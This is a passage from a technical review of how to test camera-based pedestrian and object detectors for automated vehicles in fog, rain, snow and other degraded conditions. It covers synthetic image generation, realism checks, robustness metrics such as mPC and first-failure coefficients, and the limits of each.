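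A test range given in physical units may still not cover the ODD. Chan and colleagues simulated rain only up to 7 mm per hour because the data behind their rain model went no further, so a manufacturer could not use that model to support an ODD with heavier rain. Measurements on real sensors can help in choosing a range. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) includes new laboratory methods for testing noise factors and data from winter test campaigns.

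Severity levels that depend on the detector's performance are harder to defend. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe a "low" lens scratch as tolerable for the detector and a "high" one as impairing detection. On this definition, a faint scratch counts as high if the detector is poor, and a requirement to work normally with a high scratch contradicts itself. Defining the levels by the scratch's length, width and position on the lens would give every detector the same test.

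For disturbances without an obvious physical scale, testers can use an image quality measure as the scale, as Hu and colleagues did. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving* (2024) studied networks that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Lens droplets and Gaussian noise reduced the networks' performance the most. Two measures of the difference between clean and degraded images correlated strongly with performance, but testers would need to check whether this holds for object detectors.

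Some perturbations are so severe that testing whether the detector still works is no longer useful. Baris, Li and colleagues found in *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction* that performance fell by up to 90% when they combined video compression with obstruction of more than 80% of the pixels, even after retraining. For such conditions, a manufacturer would do better to require that the vehicle recognises a blocked lens and stops safely.

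The limit may also differ between driving situations. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested AI driving planners, not detectors, and found that a single limit on sensor noise was too conservative in four of six scenarios. For a detector, the same amount of noise could be harmless when a lorry is 20 metres ahead but serious when a child is 60 metres ahead.

### Which pedestrians to include

Weather lists tend to treat the pedestrian as a constant, although people differ in ways that affect detection. The size of a person in the image follows from simple geometry:

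height in pixels = focal length in pixels × height of person ÷ distance

To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.75 metres tall appears 35 pixels high at 50 metres. A child 1.10 metres tall appears 22 pixels high, the same as the adult at about 80 metres. Occlusion adds to the difference, since a car bonnet one metre high hides roughly 57% of an adult standing right behind it but 91% of the child. A test set with adults at every distance and every degree of occlusion may therefore contain very few images as difficult as a child between parked cars.

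An average miss rate can hide a much higher miss rate in a small group. Suppose a test set contains 1,900 adults and 100 children, and the detector misses 5% of the adults and 25% of the children. That is 95 adults and 25 children, or 6% of all pedestrians. The detector would pass a test that allows a 7% miss rate, even though it misses one child in four.

A detector may miss children more often than adults only because children appear smaller in the image. Testers can check this by comparing children and adults of equal height in pixels. If the gap in miss rates disappears, size explains it, and a higher-resolution camera may help more than extra training images of children. The safety requirement must still compare the two groups at equal distance, because a vehicle needs the same distance to stop for a child as for an adult.

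Age is only one of the relevant differences. ISO 34503 counts cyclists, horse riders and people with disabilities or reduced mobility among vulnerable road users. A wheelchair user has a different outline from a walking adult, and a walking frame may partly hide the person using it. Testers should also compare miss rates by skin tone and clothing, with lighting held constant, since the effect of dark clothing at night could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of skin tone.

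These comparisons depend on labels such as age and skin tone, which annotators can rarely judge when a person is only 22 pixels high. If testers discard the uncertain cases, they compare the groups mainly at close range, where the detector misses the fewest people, and may overlook a gap that exists at 50 metres.

### Looking for conditions missing from the list

Coverage is a percentage of the conditions that people have listed. Testing all 252 situations in the grids of Shahbeigi and colleagues would give 100% coverage without any images of fog. They also note that their source list omits unusual effects, such as reflections that create ghost objects. Shortening the list can raise the percentage, so an assessor should look at the rejected entries as well as the tested ones. For example, the 106 entries that Zendel and colleagues' experts could not decide on should be investigated further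 before anyone drops them.

Engineers can use simulation to search for hazardous scenarios that nobody specified in advance. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI generates layouts of obstacles, and a simulator runs a navigation system through them. The framework flags a layout as an Area 3 scenario if the system violates a safety boundary. Engineers can then analyse it and add it to the known hazards. The search only covers what the layout format can express, such as clutter and narrow passages, so it would miss a problem with wet clothing if the format had no entry for clothing.

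No such format restricts recordings from vehicles on the road. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes labelling fleet recordings by driving behaviour and ODD conditions and counting the combinations that occur, although it leaves this to future work. The count would show which familiar conditions have too little data. To find a new kind of condition, someone would still have to look at recordings that do not fit the labels, or at objects that lidar or a human reviewer found but the camera detector missed.

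Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing road testing and found none that could fully replace it. Road testing can still miss rare conditions that don't occur during the test period. ISO 21448 therefore requires manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles after release, when a much larger fleet will encounter conditions the testers left out.

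## Producing the test images and checking their realism

Once testers have a list of conditions, they need labelled images of each one at several severities. Waiting for the weather to supply them all could take years, so most test images are at least partly artificial. There are five main sources:

| Source | How it works | Main cost | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel operations | A formula blurs, darkens or adds noise to a photograph | Almost none | Ignores how far away things are |
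| Depth-based physical models | A formula uses the distance of each pixel to calculate fog or defocus | A depth estimate for every image | Errors in depth; sunny light remains in the scene |
| Driving simulators | A graphics engine renders the whole scene and supplies the labels | Building varied scenes | Surfaces, light and camera differ from real ones |
| Generative models | A neural network repaints a clear image or video with new weather | Computing time and checking | May change, remove or invent objects |
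| Recordings in bad weather | A camera car drives through real fog, rain or snow | Waiting for the weather and labelling by hand | Few images, and no way to repeat a scene exactly |

Pixel operations suit effects that arise inside the camera, such as sensor noise. An operation's name and level are not enough to specify it, because two programs can both offer "Gaussian blur" at level 3 and blur the image by different amounts. A test report should therefore give the width of the blur in pixels. Pixel operations simulate weather poorly because its effect on an object's appearance depends on the object's distance from the camera.

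### The fog model

Fog dims the light from an object and adds light of its own, because its droplets scatter daylight towards the camera. The standard model combines both effects:

observed light = scene light × *t* + airlight × (1 − *t*)

*t* = exp(−β*d*)

Scene light is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, airlight is the brightness of the fog itself, and *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. This share equals exp(−β*d*), so it falls as the distance *d* in metres or the attenuation coefficient β increases. Thicker fog has a larger β. Visibility is the greatest distance at which *t* is at least 0.05, which works out to 2.996 ÷ β.

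Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used this model to add fog to Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs. The result, Foggy Cityscapes, comes in five densities. The last three columns give the share of an object's light that reaches the camera from each distance:

| β per metre | Visibility | 10 m | 40 m | 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
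| 0.005 | 600 m | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 82% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 74% | 30% | 9% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 55% | 9% | 1% |

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a wall 80 metres away, the outer limit of the zone in Hawkins's stop-sign example. On a scale from 0 to 1, the coat has a brightness of 0.1, the wall 0.4 and the fog 0.8. With β at 0.02, *t* is about 0.2. The coat has an apparent brightness of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66, and the wall 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. The difference between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06, or from about 77 to 15 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. At 10 metres, the same fog would leave a difference of 0.25.

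A uniform grey overlay applies the same *t* to every pixel. *DeepCert* (2021), a method for testing image classifiers, simulates haze this way, with a setting from 0 (no change) to 1 (a solid colour). An overlay of 0.8 is about right for the pedestrian at 80 metres, but it also removes 80% of the contrast of a child at 10 metres, whereas real fog of that density would remove 18%. The test is then too hard for near objects, and a weaker overlay would make it too easy for distant ones.

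The visibility that an overlay setting represents also depends on the object's distance. A setting of 0.5 matches a visibility of about 350 metres for an object 80 metres away but about 86 metres for one 20 metres away.

The physical model treats the fog as equally dense everywhere and the airlight as constant across the image. These simplifications are generally valid only by day. At night, headlamps and street lamps light the fog unevenly, so testers need another model or real recordings.

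### Errors from depth and daylight

The fog equation requires the distance of every pixel, which a photograph does not record. Sakaridis and colleagues calculated distances from pairs of photographs taken side by side, but the raw results had large holes and severe errors. They discarded distances where the colours in the two photographs did not match. They divided each image into about 2,000 small patches, fitted a flat surface to each patch with enough reliable distances, and gave each remaining patch the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. A final filter aligned the fog with the edges in the photograph.

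Such repairs can still go wrong at an object's outline, such as where a nearby pedestrian stands in front of a distant background. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reports better edges than in the original Foggy Cityscapes because its method uses the outlines that annotators drew around each object.

Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, found a different fault. A method that fills the gaps between lidar measurements placed parts of the sky only 40 to 50 metres away, which would leave the sky almost clear in fog. They instead chose a network that estimates depth from a single photograph and places the sky thousands of metres away. The network was less accurate for nearer objects, with about 81% of its distances within 25% of the true value, against 97% for the lidar-based method. If it estimates that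 a pedestrian 80 metres away is only 60 metres away, the fog model with β at 0.02 lets through 30% of the light instead of 20%, and the pedestrian is about 50% more visible than in real fog.

The lighting in the original photographs is another source of error, because adding fog leaves sharp shadows in place. Most Cityscapes photographs show clear skies, so Sakaridis and colleagues kept only scenes with an overcast sky in which the software had taken the airlight from a pixel of sky. Of 3,475 finely labelled photographs, 550 met both criteria. A manufacturer that adds fog to its whole clear-weather archive will test partly on foggy images with sharp shadows.

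In *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues used depth from stereo cameras to simulate haze and defocus, and found cases where the performance of person detectors dropped sharply after changes that people could barely notice. In the worst examples, moderate blur or haze lowered the detector's confidence in a person so far that a threshold low enough to keep the detection would produce 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false detections. If the original threshold gave one false detection in 10,000 images, the new one would give between one in ten images and ten in every image. These examples were chosen because they changed the most, so they show that such failures can occur but not how often. The team could also predict robustness to some depth-aware perturbations from tests without depth data, so simple pixel operations may serve as a first screening.

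### Simulators and generative models

A simulator avoids depth errors because the software contains the exact distance to every surface. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) adds fog to fully rendered street scenes, each built for a single image, and links the artefacts in Foggy Cityscapes to inaccurate depth.

Simulators can also render the same scene twice and change only the weather. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) did this for detectors that look for drones. Compared with clear weather, snow raised the miss rate by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of false boxes hardly changed. Mean average precision fell by only 8.1 and 6.2 points, respectively. Two sets of real photographs would isolate the effect of weather less precisely, because the drones would be in different places. But both the snow and the drones in this comparison were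 rendered, and a detector may respond differently to real snow.

Generative models can add convincing weather to real photographs, including wet roads and settled snow, but they can also change other parts of the scene. When *AutoWeather4D* (2026) compared programs that convert the weather in driving videos, one general-purpose video editor added pieces of architecture. The paper's method reduces such errors by tying the new weather to the geometry of the scene.

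An invented building may not affect a test of a pedestrian detector, but changes to pedestrians do. If the generator removes a pedestrian but the label stays, the scoring software counts a miss even though the pedestrian is no longer in the image. If it adds an unlabeled pedestrian, the software counts a correct detection as a false positive. The generator can also make the test too easy by redrawing a faint figure in fog with a sharper outline than any camera would record.

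Developers have begun to automate the checking of edited images. *HorizonWeaver* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to discard edits that look unrealistic. After an edit meant to remove an object, the model also checks whether an object of that class is still visible. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) uses such a model to draw new boxes around inserted objects and accepts an edit only if the geometry is valid and the pixels inside each box have changed. Its checks concern inserted objects, so the system could still alter a pedestrian from the original photograph when it changes the weather.

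A weather test would need a check that every labelled object is still in the edited image. A manufacturer should be careful about leaving this check to a model. Thick fog may hide a pedestrian from both the checking model and the detector, so discarding every image in which the checking model finds nobody would remove the hardest images along with the faulty ones. A person who compares the edited image with the original can tell whether the pedestrian is obscured by fog or was removed by the edit.

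### Real and artificial bad weather

Recordings in real weather include effects that synthetic images tend to omit, such as ice on the lens or cars covered in snow, but few such recordings exist. Foggy Driving, Sakaridis and colleagues' test set of real foggy scenes, has 101 images, 51 taken with a phone in Zurich and 50 from the web. Only 33 have labels detailed enough for testing detectors, and these show 236 people, so one more missed person raises the miss rate by 0.4 percentage points. DAWN, which Taylor and colleagues used for their weather categories, covers fog, rain, snow and sand.

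For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drove about 700 km on roads in and around Beijing during one winter. They collected 1,604 frames in fog, 2,206 in light snow and 1,198 in moderate snow. The frames come from short sequences averaging 67 labelled frames each, so the fog data probably covers only about 24 separate stretches of road. They made the labels from lidar data, which helps when the camera image is unclear, though snowflakes also add noise to lidar.

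Test tracks offer a middle option, in which a real camera films through real drops from a sprinkler system. The drops may differ from those of natural rain, and the intensity may not match the setting on the control panel. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at CARISSMA, a German test facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. A detector that passed there at the 50 mm setting would therefore have been tested at only about 31 mm per hour.

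Rain from sprinklers is also uneven. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found clear differences between points under a single setting. They propose describing each sensor line of sight by its equivalent natural rainfall, the uncertainty of that estimate and the similarity of its drops to natural ones. One of the two best lines had an equivalent rainfall of 11.54 ± 0.31 mm per hour, but a drop similarity of only 0.43. They checked the sensor response with lidar, so a manufacturer would have to repeat that check with its camera.

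### Whether synthetic results predict real ones

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many models trained on Cityscapes. These models label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The team scored them on 15 synthetic perturbations and on ACDC, a dataset of real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. For the synthetic perturbations, the team used the middle of five severity levels because Michaelis and colleagues had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong.

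The average score over all synthetic perturbations had a Pearson correlation of 0.759 with the score on real conditions, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between synthetic brightness changes and real night. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. The synthetic fog in this set is a two-dimensional effect without depth, which may partly explain its low correlation.

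Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic perturbations are a reliable proxy for comparing models. That may be true when choosing between models by average score, but it does not help much in setting a pass mark. If every model scored 15 points lower in real fog than in synthetic fog, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be 1, yet a model that just passed the synthetic test would fall 15 points below the pass mark in real fog.

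Wang and colleagues measured such gaps directly. They trained SMOKE, a detector that estimates three-dimensional boxes from one camera image, on clear scenes and tested it on cars in real and simulated conditions. The table gives average precision in per cent for three simulation methods:

| Condition | Real | 3D_Corruptions_AD | MultiCorrupt | RoboDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
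| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 16.4 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 30.6 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 31.5 |

In light snow, the detector's scores on simulated images roughly matched its score on real ones. In fog, its simulated scores were about three to four times its real score, so it would have met a pass mark of 20 on all three simulations. A fourth method gave 38.78 in every condition, which suggests that it left the camera images unchanged. The real and simulated frames show different scenes, so if the cars in real fog were farther away, part of the gap would be due to distance rather than unrealistic simulation.

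The ranking of detectors can also change between synthetic and real images. Mohamed and Huang trained three detectors of the same type, one on clear images from the Waymo driving dataset and two on versions with synthetic fog. In synthetic fog with 150 metres of visibility, the clear-trained detector had a mean average precision of 0.264 and both fog-trained detectors reached 0.319. On 1,140 photographs of real fog, the clear-trained detector scored 0.065, slightly ahead of the other two at 0.063 and 0.059. A manufacturer that chose by the synthetic test would have picked a fog-trained detector, which had no advantage in real fog.

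The real photographs came from a different camera and region, which probably accounts for much of the drop from 0.264 to 0.065. A detector trained on about 800 of these photographs reached 0.255 on held-out ones. The experiment had no clear-weather images from the same camera, so it cannot separate the effect of the fog from that of the new camera and region.

Mohamed and Huang also asked 22 people to choose the more realistic of two foggy images, and they preferred the new fog to an earlier method's in 92.95% of 440 comparisons. But when Mohamed and Huang used each kind of fog to prepare detectors for real fog, they found no significant difference in detection. A realistic appearance is therefore weak evidence that a test image is valid. Image-quality scores have a similar weakness. *FogDrive* (2026) used programs that remove fog from images and found that a detector did not find the most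 vehicles in the images scored as most similar to the clear original.

The evidence against synthetic fog is stronger than that against synthetic snow, but it comes from a few studies with different tasks and datasets. Synthetic images remain useful for finding weaknesses, because engineers can investigate each failure and see whether an artefact caused it. When a detector passes, there is no failure to investigate, so the result needs support from tests on real images.

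### Checks on a set of test images

An assessor can start by checking the labels. Mohamed and Huang kept the original boxes for all foggy images, even at a visibility of 50 metres. In such fog, the pedestrian in the dark coat at 80 metres differs from the wall by less than one brightness step, so the image contains no trace of her. Counting her as an ordinary miss attributes the fog's effect to the detector, but deleting her label hides that the vehicle would be driving towards someone it cannot detect. Testers should report such objects separately and use them to set the visibility limit of the ODD. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, reports how many labels are lost when added objects cover people. The loss more than tripled from the mildest to the strongest level.

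Severity should rise smoothly from one level to the next. At 80 metres, the five fog densities in Foggy Cityscapes let through 67%, 45%, 20%, 9% and 1% of the light, and testers can check this in the finished images by measuring the contrast of the same object at each level. If missed detections then jump between two neighbouring levels, testers should add levels in between and look at the images, because the cause may be a real limit of the detector or a fault in the image generator. Physical rain tests can also give results that don't worsen steadily. In one experiment described by Xia and colleagues, lidar returns from a target fell as artificial rain became heavier but partly recovered at 120 mm per hour, probably because the facility had used different nozzles.

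In video, the effects must also be consistent from frame to frame. Flicker can make a test too easy. If a generator draws new snowflakes at random in every frame and the detector has a 50% chance of finding a pedestrian each time, the detector will almost certainly find her at least once in ten frames. A drop of water on a real lens stays in place and could hide her in all ten. Flicker can also make a test too hard, because the tracker may never start a track. *Controllable Weather Synthesis and Removal with Video Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a generator that keeps weather consistent over time, but only in fairly short videos. For fog, an assessor can follow a parked car through the sequence and check that its contrast changes only with distance.

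Finally, the manufacturer needs a sample of real-weather images from its own camera. *CrowdCC* used real photographs to set the strength of its synthetic rain and snow, keeping selected image statistics between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values in the real photographs. *CrowdCC* notes that this does not show whether models would rank the same in real weather. To find out, testers have to run the detectors on both real and synthetic images.

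A useful sample of real images covers the same roads in clear and bad weather, with visibility or rainfall measured. Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians in clear images, 10% in synthetic fog and 18% in real fog of the same visibility, with pedestrians at similar distances. The synthetic fog reproduces only 6 of the 14 percentage points that real fog adds to the miss rate. Engineers can improve the simulation or require a lower miss rate on synthetic images, but an adjustment based on this detector in fog may be wrong for another detector or for rain. If they adjust the simulation until it matches the sample, they need a second sample to test the match.

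## Measuring how detection degrades

Most testers use one of two designs to measure how detection degrades. A *fixed-severity test* applies each perturbation at a few set levels and scores the detector at each one. A *first-failure test* makes an image gradually worse and records the severity at which the detector's output first changes.

### Fixed-severity tests

Many current benchmarks follow the design that Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They applied 15 types of perturbation, which they call corruptions, to three public datasets, with five severity levels for each type. The perturbations cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation.

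Each detector therefore gets 15 × 5 = 75 scores per dataset, which two numbers summarise:

mPC = sum of the 75 scores ÷ 75

rPC = mPC ÷ score on the clean images

Here mPC stands for *mean performance under corruption* and rPC for *relative performance under corruption*. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one:

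| Dataset | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (everyday photographs) | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects, while the PASCAL images are rather simple. The scoring rules also differ: PASCAL requires an IoU of only 0.5, while COCO and Cityscapes use COCO's stricter average over several IoU thresholds. A perturbation that only makes the boxes less accurate can therefore lower the COCO and Cityscapes scores without changing the PASCAL score.

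rPC is a poor basis for choosing a detector. In one experiment, the team trained Faster R-CNN on COCO images repainted with the textures of randomly chosen paintings. This version kept 65.6% of its clean score, compared with 50.2% for the standard version. But its clean score was 21.5, so it scored 14.1 on perturbed images, while the standard version scored 18.2. A manufacturer that chose by rPC would pick the detector that is worse on both clean and perturbed images.

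The ratio can also rise when the drop in score stays the same. A larger feature-extraction network raised the clean COCO score from 36.3 to 41.3 and rPC from 50.2% to 56.6%, although the perturbations lowered both versions' scores by about 18 points. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC and report the clean score and rPC alongside it.

But a detector can fail dangerously in a single condition with little effect on its mPC. If its score at each of the two highest fog levels fell from 20 to 0, its mPC would fall by only 2 × 20 ÷ 75, or about 0.5 points. The average also doesn't account for how often a vehicle will meet each condition.

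Severity levels are not comparable between perturbations, so level 3 noise is not equivalent to level 3 fog. Michaelis and colleagues measured how much each perturbation changed the pixel values and found that, if anything, detectors did slightly better under the perturbations that changed them more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightening alter the whole image but leave local structure intact, whereas impulse noise alters only a few pixels but has a drastic effect.

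### The comparison with real weather

To test whether synthetic results carry over to real conditions, Michaelis and colleagues used BDD100k, a set of 100,000 driving videos labelled by weather and time of day. A Faster R-CNN trained on clear-weather images had an average precision of 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Another, trained on daytime images, had an average precision of 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. The 0.2-point loss in rain is weak evidence of robustness, because many images labelled "rainy" show only wet roads.

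They also used Foggy Cityscapes, whose fog is synthetic but depends on distance. The score fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 at visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres.

Michaelis and colleagues conclude that performance on synthetic perturbations is connected to performance on natural ones. Their main evidence is that a detector trained on both standard and repainted images did better on the synthetic perturbations and in every natural condition. It gained 5.0 points on the perturbed Cityscapes images, but only 0.4 in real rain, 0.6 in real snow and 1.0 at night. The experiment suggests that a change that helps on synthetic images may also help on real ones, but a manufacturer could not use the size of the synthetic gain to predict the size of the real one.

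### Results for current detectors

More recent detectors still lose accuracy as images get worse. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on COCO images with mixed perturbations. The mean average precision of all four fell steadily as severity increased. Under individual perturbations, it fell steadily in most cases. Perturbations from robustness benchmarks generally reduced accuracy more than distortions from image-quality research, which may leave the structure of objects intact.

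*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) covers the same four detector families. For YOLOv10 and RT-DETR, it reports both the relative loss and the absolute score at each severity level, so readers can check whether a detector with a small relative loss also scores well.

Perturbations can make a detector lose almost all of its accuracy. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) tested YOLO-World, which finds objects described in words, on the COCO version of the 15 perturbations. YOLO-World's mean average precision approached zero at high levels of pixelation and three types of noise. In *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark of surveillance footage, strong noise, motion blur or snow each cut the score of the detector Deformable-DETR to about a third.

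Detectors that estimate three-dimensional boxes often combine cameras with lidar. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) applies 27 perturbations of the two sensors' data to the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes. On nuScenes, *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a mean average precision of 74.9 on clean data and 68.5 under these perturbations, a relative loss of 8.55%. An earlier detector, RoboFusion, had almost the same relative loss, 8.58%, but its score under perturbation was 4.6 points lower. However, RoboFusion scored 1.9 points higher in snow, so it would be the better choice for a vehicle that mainly has to cope with snow.

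A small loss of accuracy in a system that combines camera and lidar does not show that its camera detector is robust. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that all the models it tested lost much more accuracy when the lidar data were perturbed than when the camera images were. The models may rely mainly on the lidar. On the original KITTI data, *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) lists an average precision of 83.11 for one lidar-only detector and 9.01 for one camera-only detector. If a manufacturer relies on the camera as a backup for the lidar, it has to test the camera detector alone.

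### A first-failure test

Fixed levels leave gaps. If a detector passes at level 3 and fails at level 4, the test does not show where between them it broke down. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, propose searching for that point in each image:

1. Run the detector on the original image and record the class and box it returns.
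2. Add the perturbation at a strength between 0 (no change) and 1 (the maximum), starting at 0 and rising in steps of 0.025.
3. Run the detector again at each step and compare its output with the output for the original image. The two count as the same if the class is the same and the boxes overlap by more than a set amount.
4. Stop at the first strength where they differ. This is the image's *first failure coefficient*.

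The detector's score for a condition is the mean of this coefficient over all test images. The coefficient is undefined for an image on which the detector never fails, but the published algorithm treats such an image as a failure at about full strength.

Pettersen and Zhu used 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO. The software library Automold added seven effects to them. The team tested YOLOv5s, YOLOv11s, Faster R-CNN and a model it calls Detectron2, which is the name of a library containing several detectors. The table gives the mean first failure for each, with the standard deviation between images in brackets:

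| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.700 (0.184) | 0.611 (0.275) | 0.590 (0.261) | 0.542 (0.251) |
| Rain | 0.621 (0.204) | 0.402 (0.239) | 0.394 (0.259) | 0.404 (0.209) |
| Snow | 0.365 (0.178) | 0.151 (0.177) | 0.193 (0.233) | 0.125 (0.201) |
| Shadow | 0.512 (0.038) | 0.195 (0.211) | 0.202 (0.253) | 0.104 (0.160) |
| Sun flare | 0.844 (0.136) | 0.527 (0.255) | 0.504 (0.293) | 0.545 (0.367) |
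| Brightening | 1.000 (0.000) | 0.250 (0.287) | 0.240 (0.315) | 0.165 (0.278) |
| Darkening | 0.988 (0.015) | 0.905 (0.242) | 0.886 (0.244) | 0.885 (0.275) |
| Mean of all seven | 0.719 | 0.435 | 0.430 | 0.396 |

Faster R-CNN had the highest mean in every condition. Pettersen and Zhu also conclude from the table that YOLOv11s improves on YOLOv5s in most conditions but is less robust in snow and shadow. The means of the two YOLO models differ by at most 0.042, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.32 between images. One would need the difference between the models on each image to tell whether these gaps are more than chance.

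Some of the results probably reflect the image generator, Automold. In snow, the confidence of all the models dropped sharply between strengths of 0 and 0.025, then gradually recovered. In rain, it fell abruptly at about 0.4 and 0.6. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these drops to Automold because they affected every model at once. Faster R-CNN's results for shadow also look odd. Their standard deviation of 0.038 means the model failed at nearly the same strength in almost every image, possibly because the shadows themselves change abruptly near half strength.

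The darkening results need particular caution because a darkened daytime photograph has no headlamp glare and none of the extra noise of a camera working in low light. Confidence stayed high up to a darkening strength of 0.90 to 0.95, and Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the models can operate effectively at night. On real night images, however, the daytime-trained detector in the experiment by Michaelis and colleagues lost more than a quarter of its score.

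### Why the mean is not a safe limit

Faster R-CNN first fails at a mean fog level of 0.70. Pettersen and Zhu infer that the detector can be expected to fail above this level, and they call the limit "actionable safety information". A manufacturer might then allow a vehicle that uses the detector to drive in any fog below 0.70.

That would be a mistake, because the mean lies in the middle of the results. If the first failures are roughly normally distributed, half the images fail before 0.70. A strength of 0.50 is 0.20 ÷ 0.184 = 1.09 standard deviations below the mean, and about 14% of the images fail before that. Limits for lower failure rates follow from the same formula, mean − *z* × standard deviation, where *z* depends on the share of failures a manufacturer is willing to accept:

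| Share of images that fail before the limit | *z* | Limit for fog strength |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 14% | 1.09 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 0.27 |

The distribution may not be normal, and many more images could then fail early with the same mean and standard deviation. Suppose the detector first fails at 0.50 in 46% of the images and at 0.87 in the other 54%. The mean is still 0.70 and the standard deviation is still about 0.184. For Detectron2 in snow, the distribution cannot be normal, because a normal distribution would put 27% of the first failures below zero.

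Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that finding a safe threshold may require combining the mean with the standard deviation. Publishing all the first failures in order would be better, because readers could then find the strength at which 1% or 5% of the images have failed. With 100 images, neither point would be precise, since the 5% point depends on about five images and the 1% point on a single one.

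Like Hawkins's haze level, the limit would need a physical unit. Pettersen and Zhu say that testers must first calibrate the scale against visibility in fog and millimetres of rain per hour.

### What counts as a failure

The test compares the detector's output on a perturbed image with its output on the original, so nobody has to label the images. It measures whether the output is stable, not whether it is correct. If the detector misses a pedestrian in both the clear and the foggy image, the test records no failure. If it misses her in the clear image but finds her in light fog, the test may record a failure even though the result has improved.

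Pettersen and Zhu also reduce each image to its best recognised object, which they list as a possible source of error. If an image shows a large car and a distant pedestrian, the detector could stop detecting the pedestrian in thin fog, and the test would not register this as long as the car remained the best recognised object. Conversely, if an image shows two cars and fog changes which one has the higher confidence, the new box does not overlap with the old one, and the test records a failure even though the detector still finds both cars.

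The paper does not give the confidence threshold, which can affect the score more than the detector does. Suppose the confidence for a pedestrian is 0.9 in the clear image and falls linearly to 0 at full fog. The detector stops detecting her at a fog strength of 0.45 if the threshold is 0.5, but not until 0.95 if the threshold is 0.05. Detection programs have different default thresholds, so if the team left them unchanged, some of Faster R-CNN's lead could come from its settings. The paper also does not state the required overlap between boxes, which has a similar effect.

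Failures can also disappear as the perturbation gets stronger. Pettersen and Zhu call a detector *monotonic* if, once it fails, it keeps failing at every higher strength. They leave open whether real detectors are monotonic, so they test every step, starting from the lowest strength. Binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle of the range and discards half of it, would be faster but could miss an early failure if the detector had recovered by the middle.

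Recording the first failure is cautious, because the vehicle should not depend on a detector that fails at 0.1 and recovers at 0.2. But the score then depends on the size of the steps. Suppose, as an extreme case, that random snowflakes make the detector fail 5% of the time at every strength. With steps of 0.025, the mean first failure would be about 0.44. With steps of 0.01, it would be about 0.20, because the detector has more chances to fail before the snow reaches any given strength. Pettersen and Zhu suggest smaller steps to make the measurement more accurate, but with random effects, smaller steps would also lower the scores.

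Testers can avoid this problem by generating several images at each perturbation strength and plotting the share of labelled objects that the detector misses. If the curve rises, falls and rises again, they can look at the images to find out why.

### Training on perturbed images

Developers often respond to poor results by adding perturbed images to the training data. This can make the detector more robust in general or only improve its performance on the perturbations in the test.

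Pettersen and Zhu studied four versions of a YOLOv5s detector that a racing team at Oxford Brookes University uses to find cones beside a track. The baseline had no training on bad weather. The second version was trained further on synthetic images of all seven conditions and on extra images of orange cones, which had been rare in the original data. The third version's training added images of orange cones in synthetic bad weather, and the fourth's added real images taken in difficult conditions.

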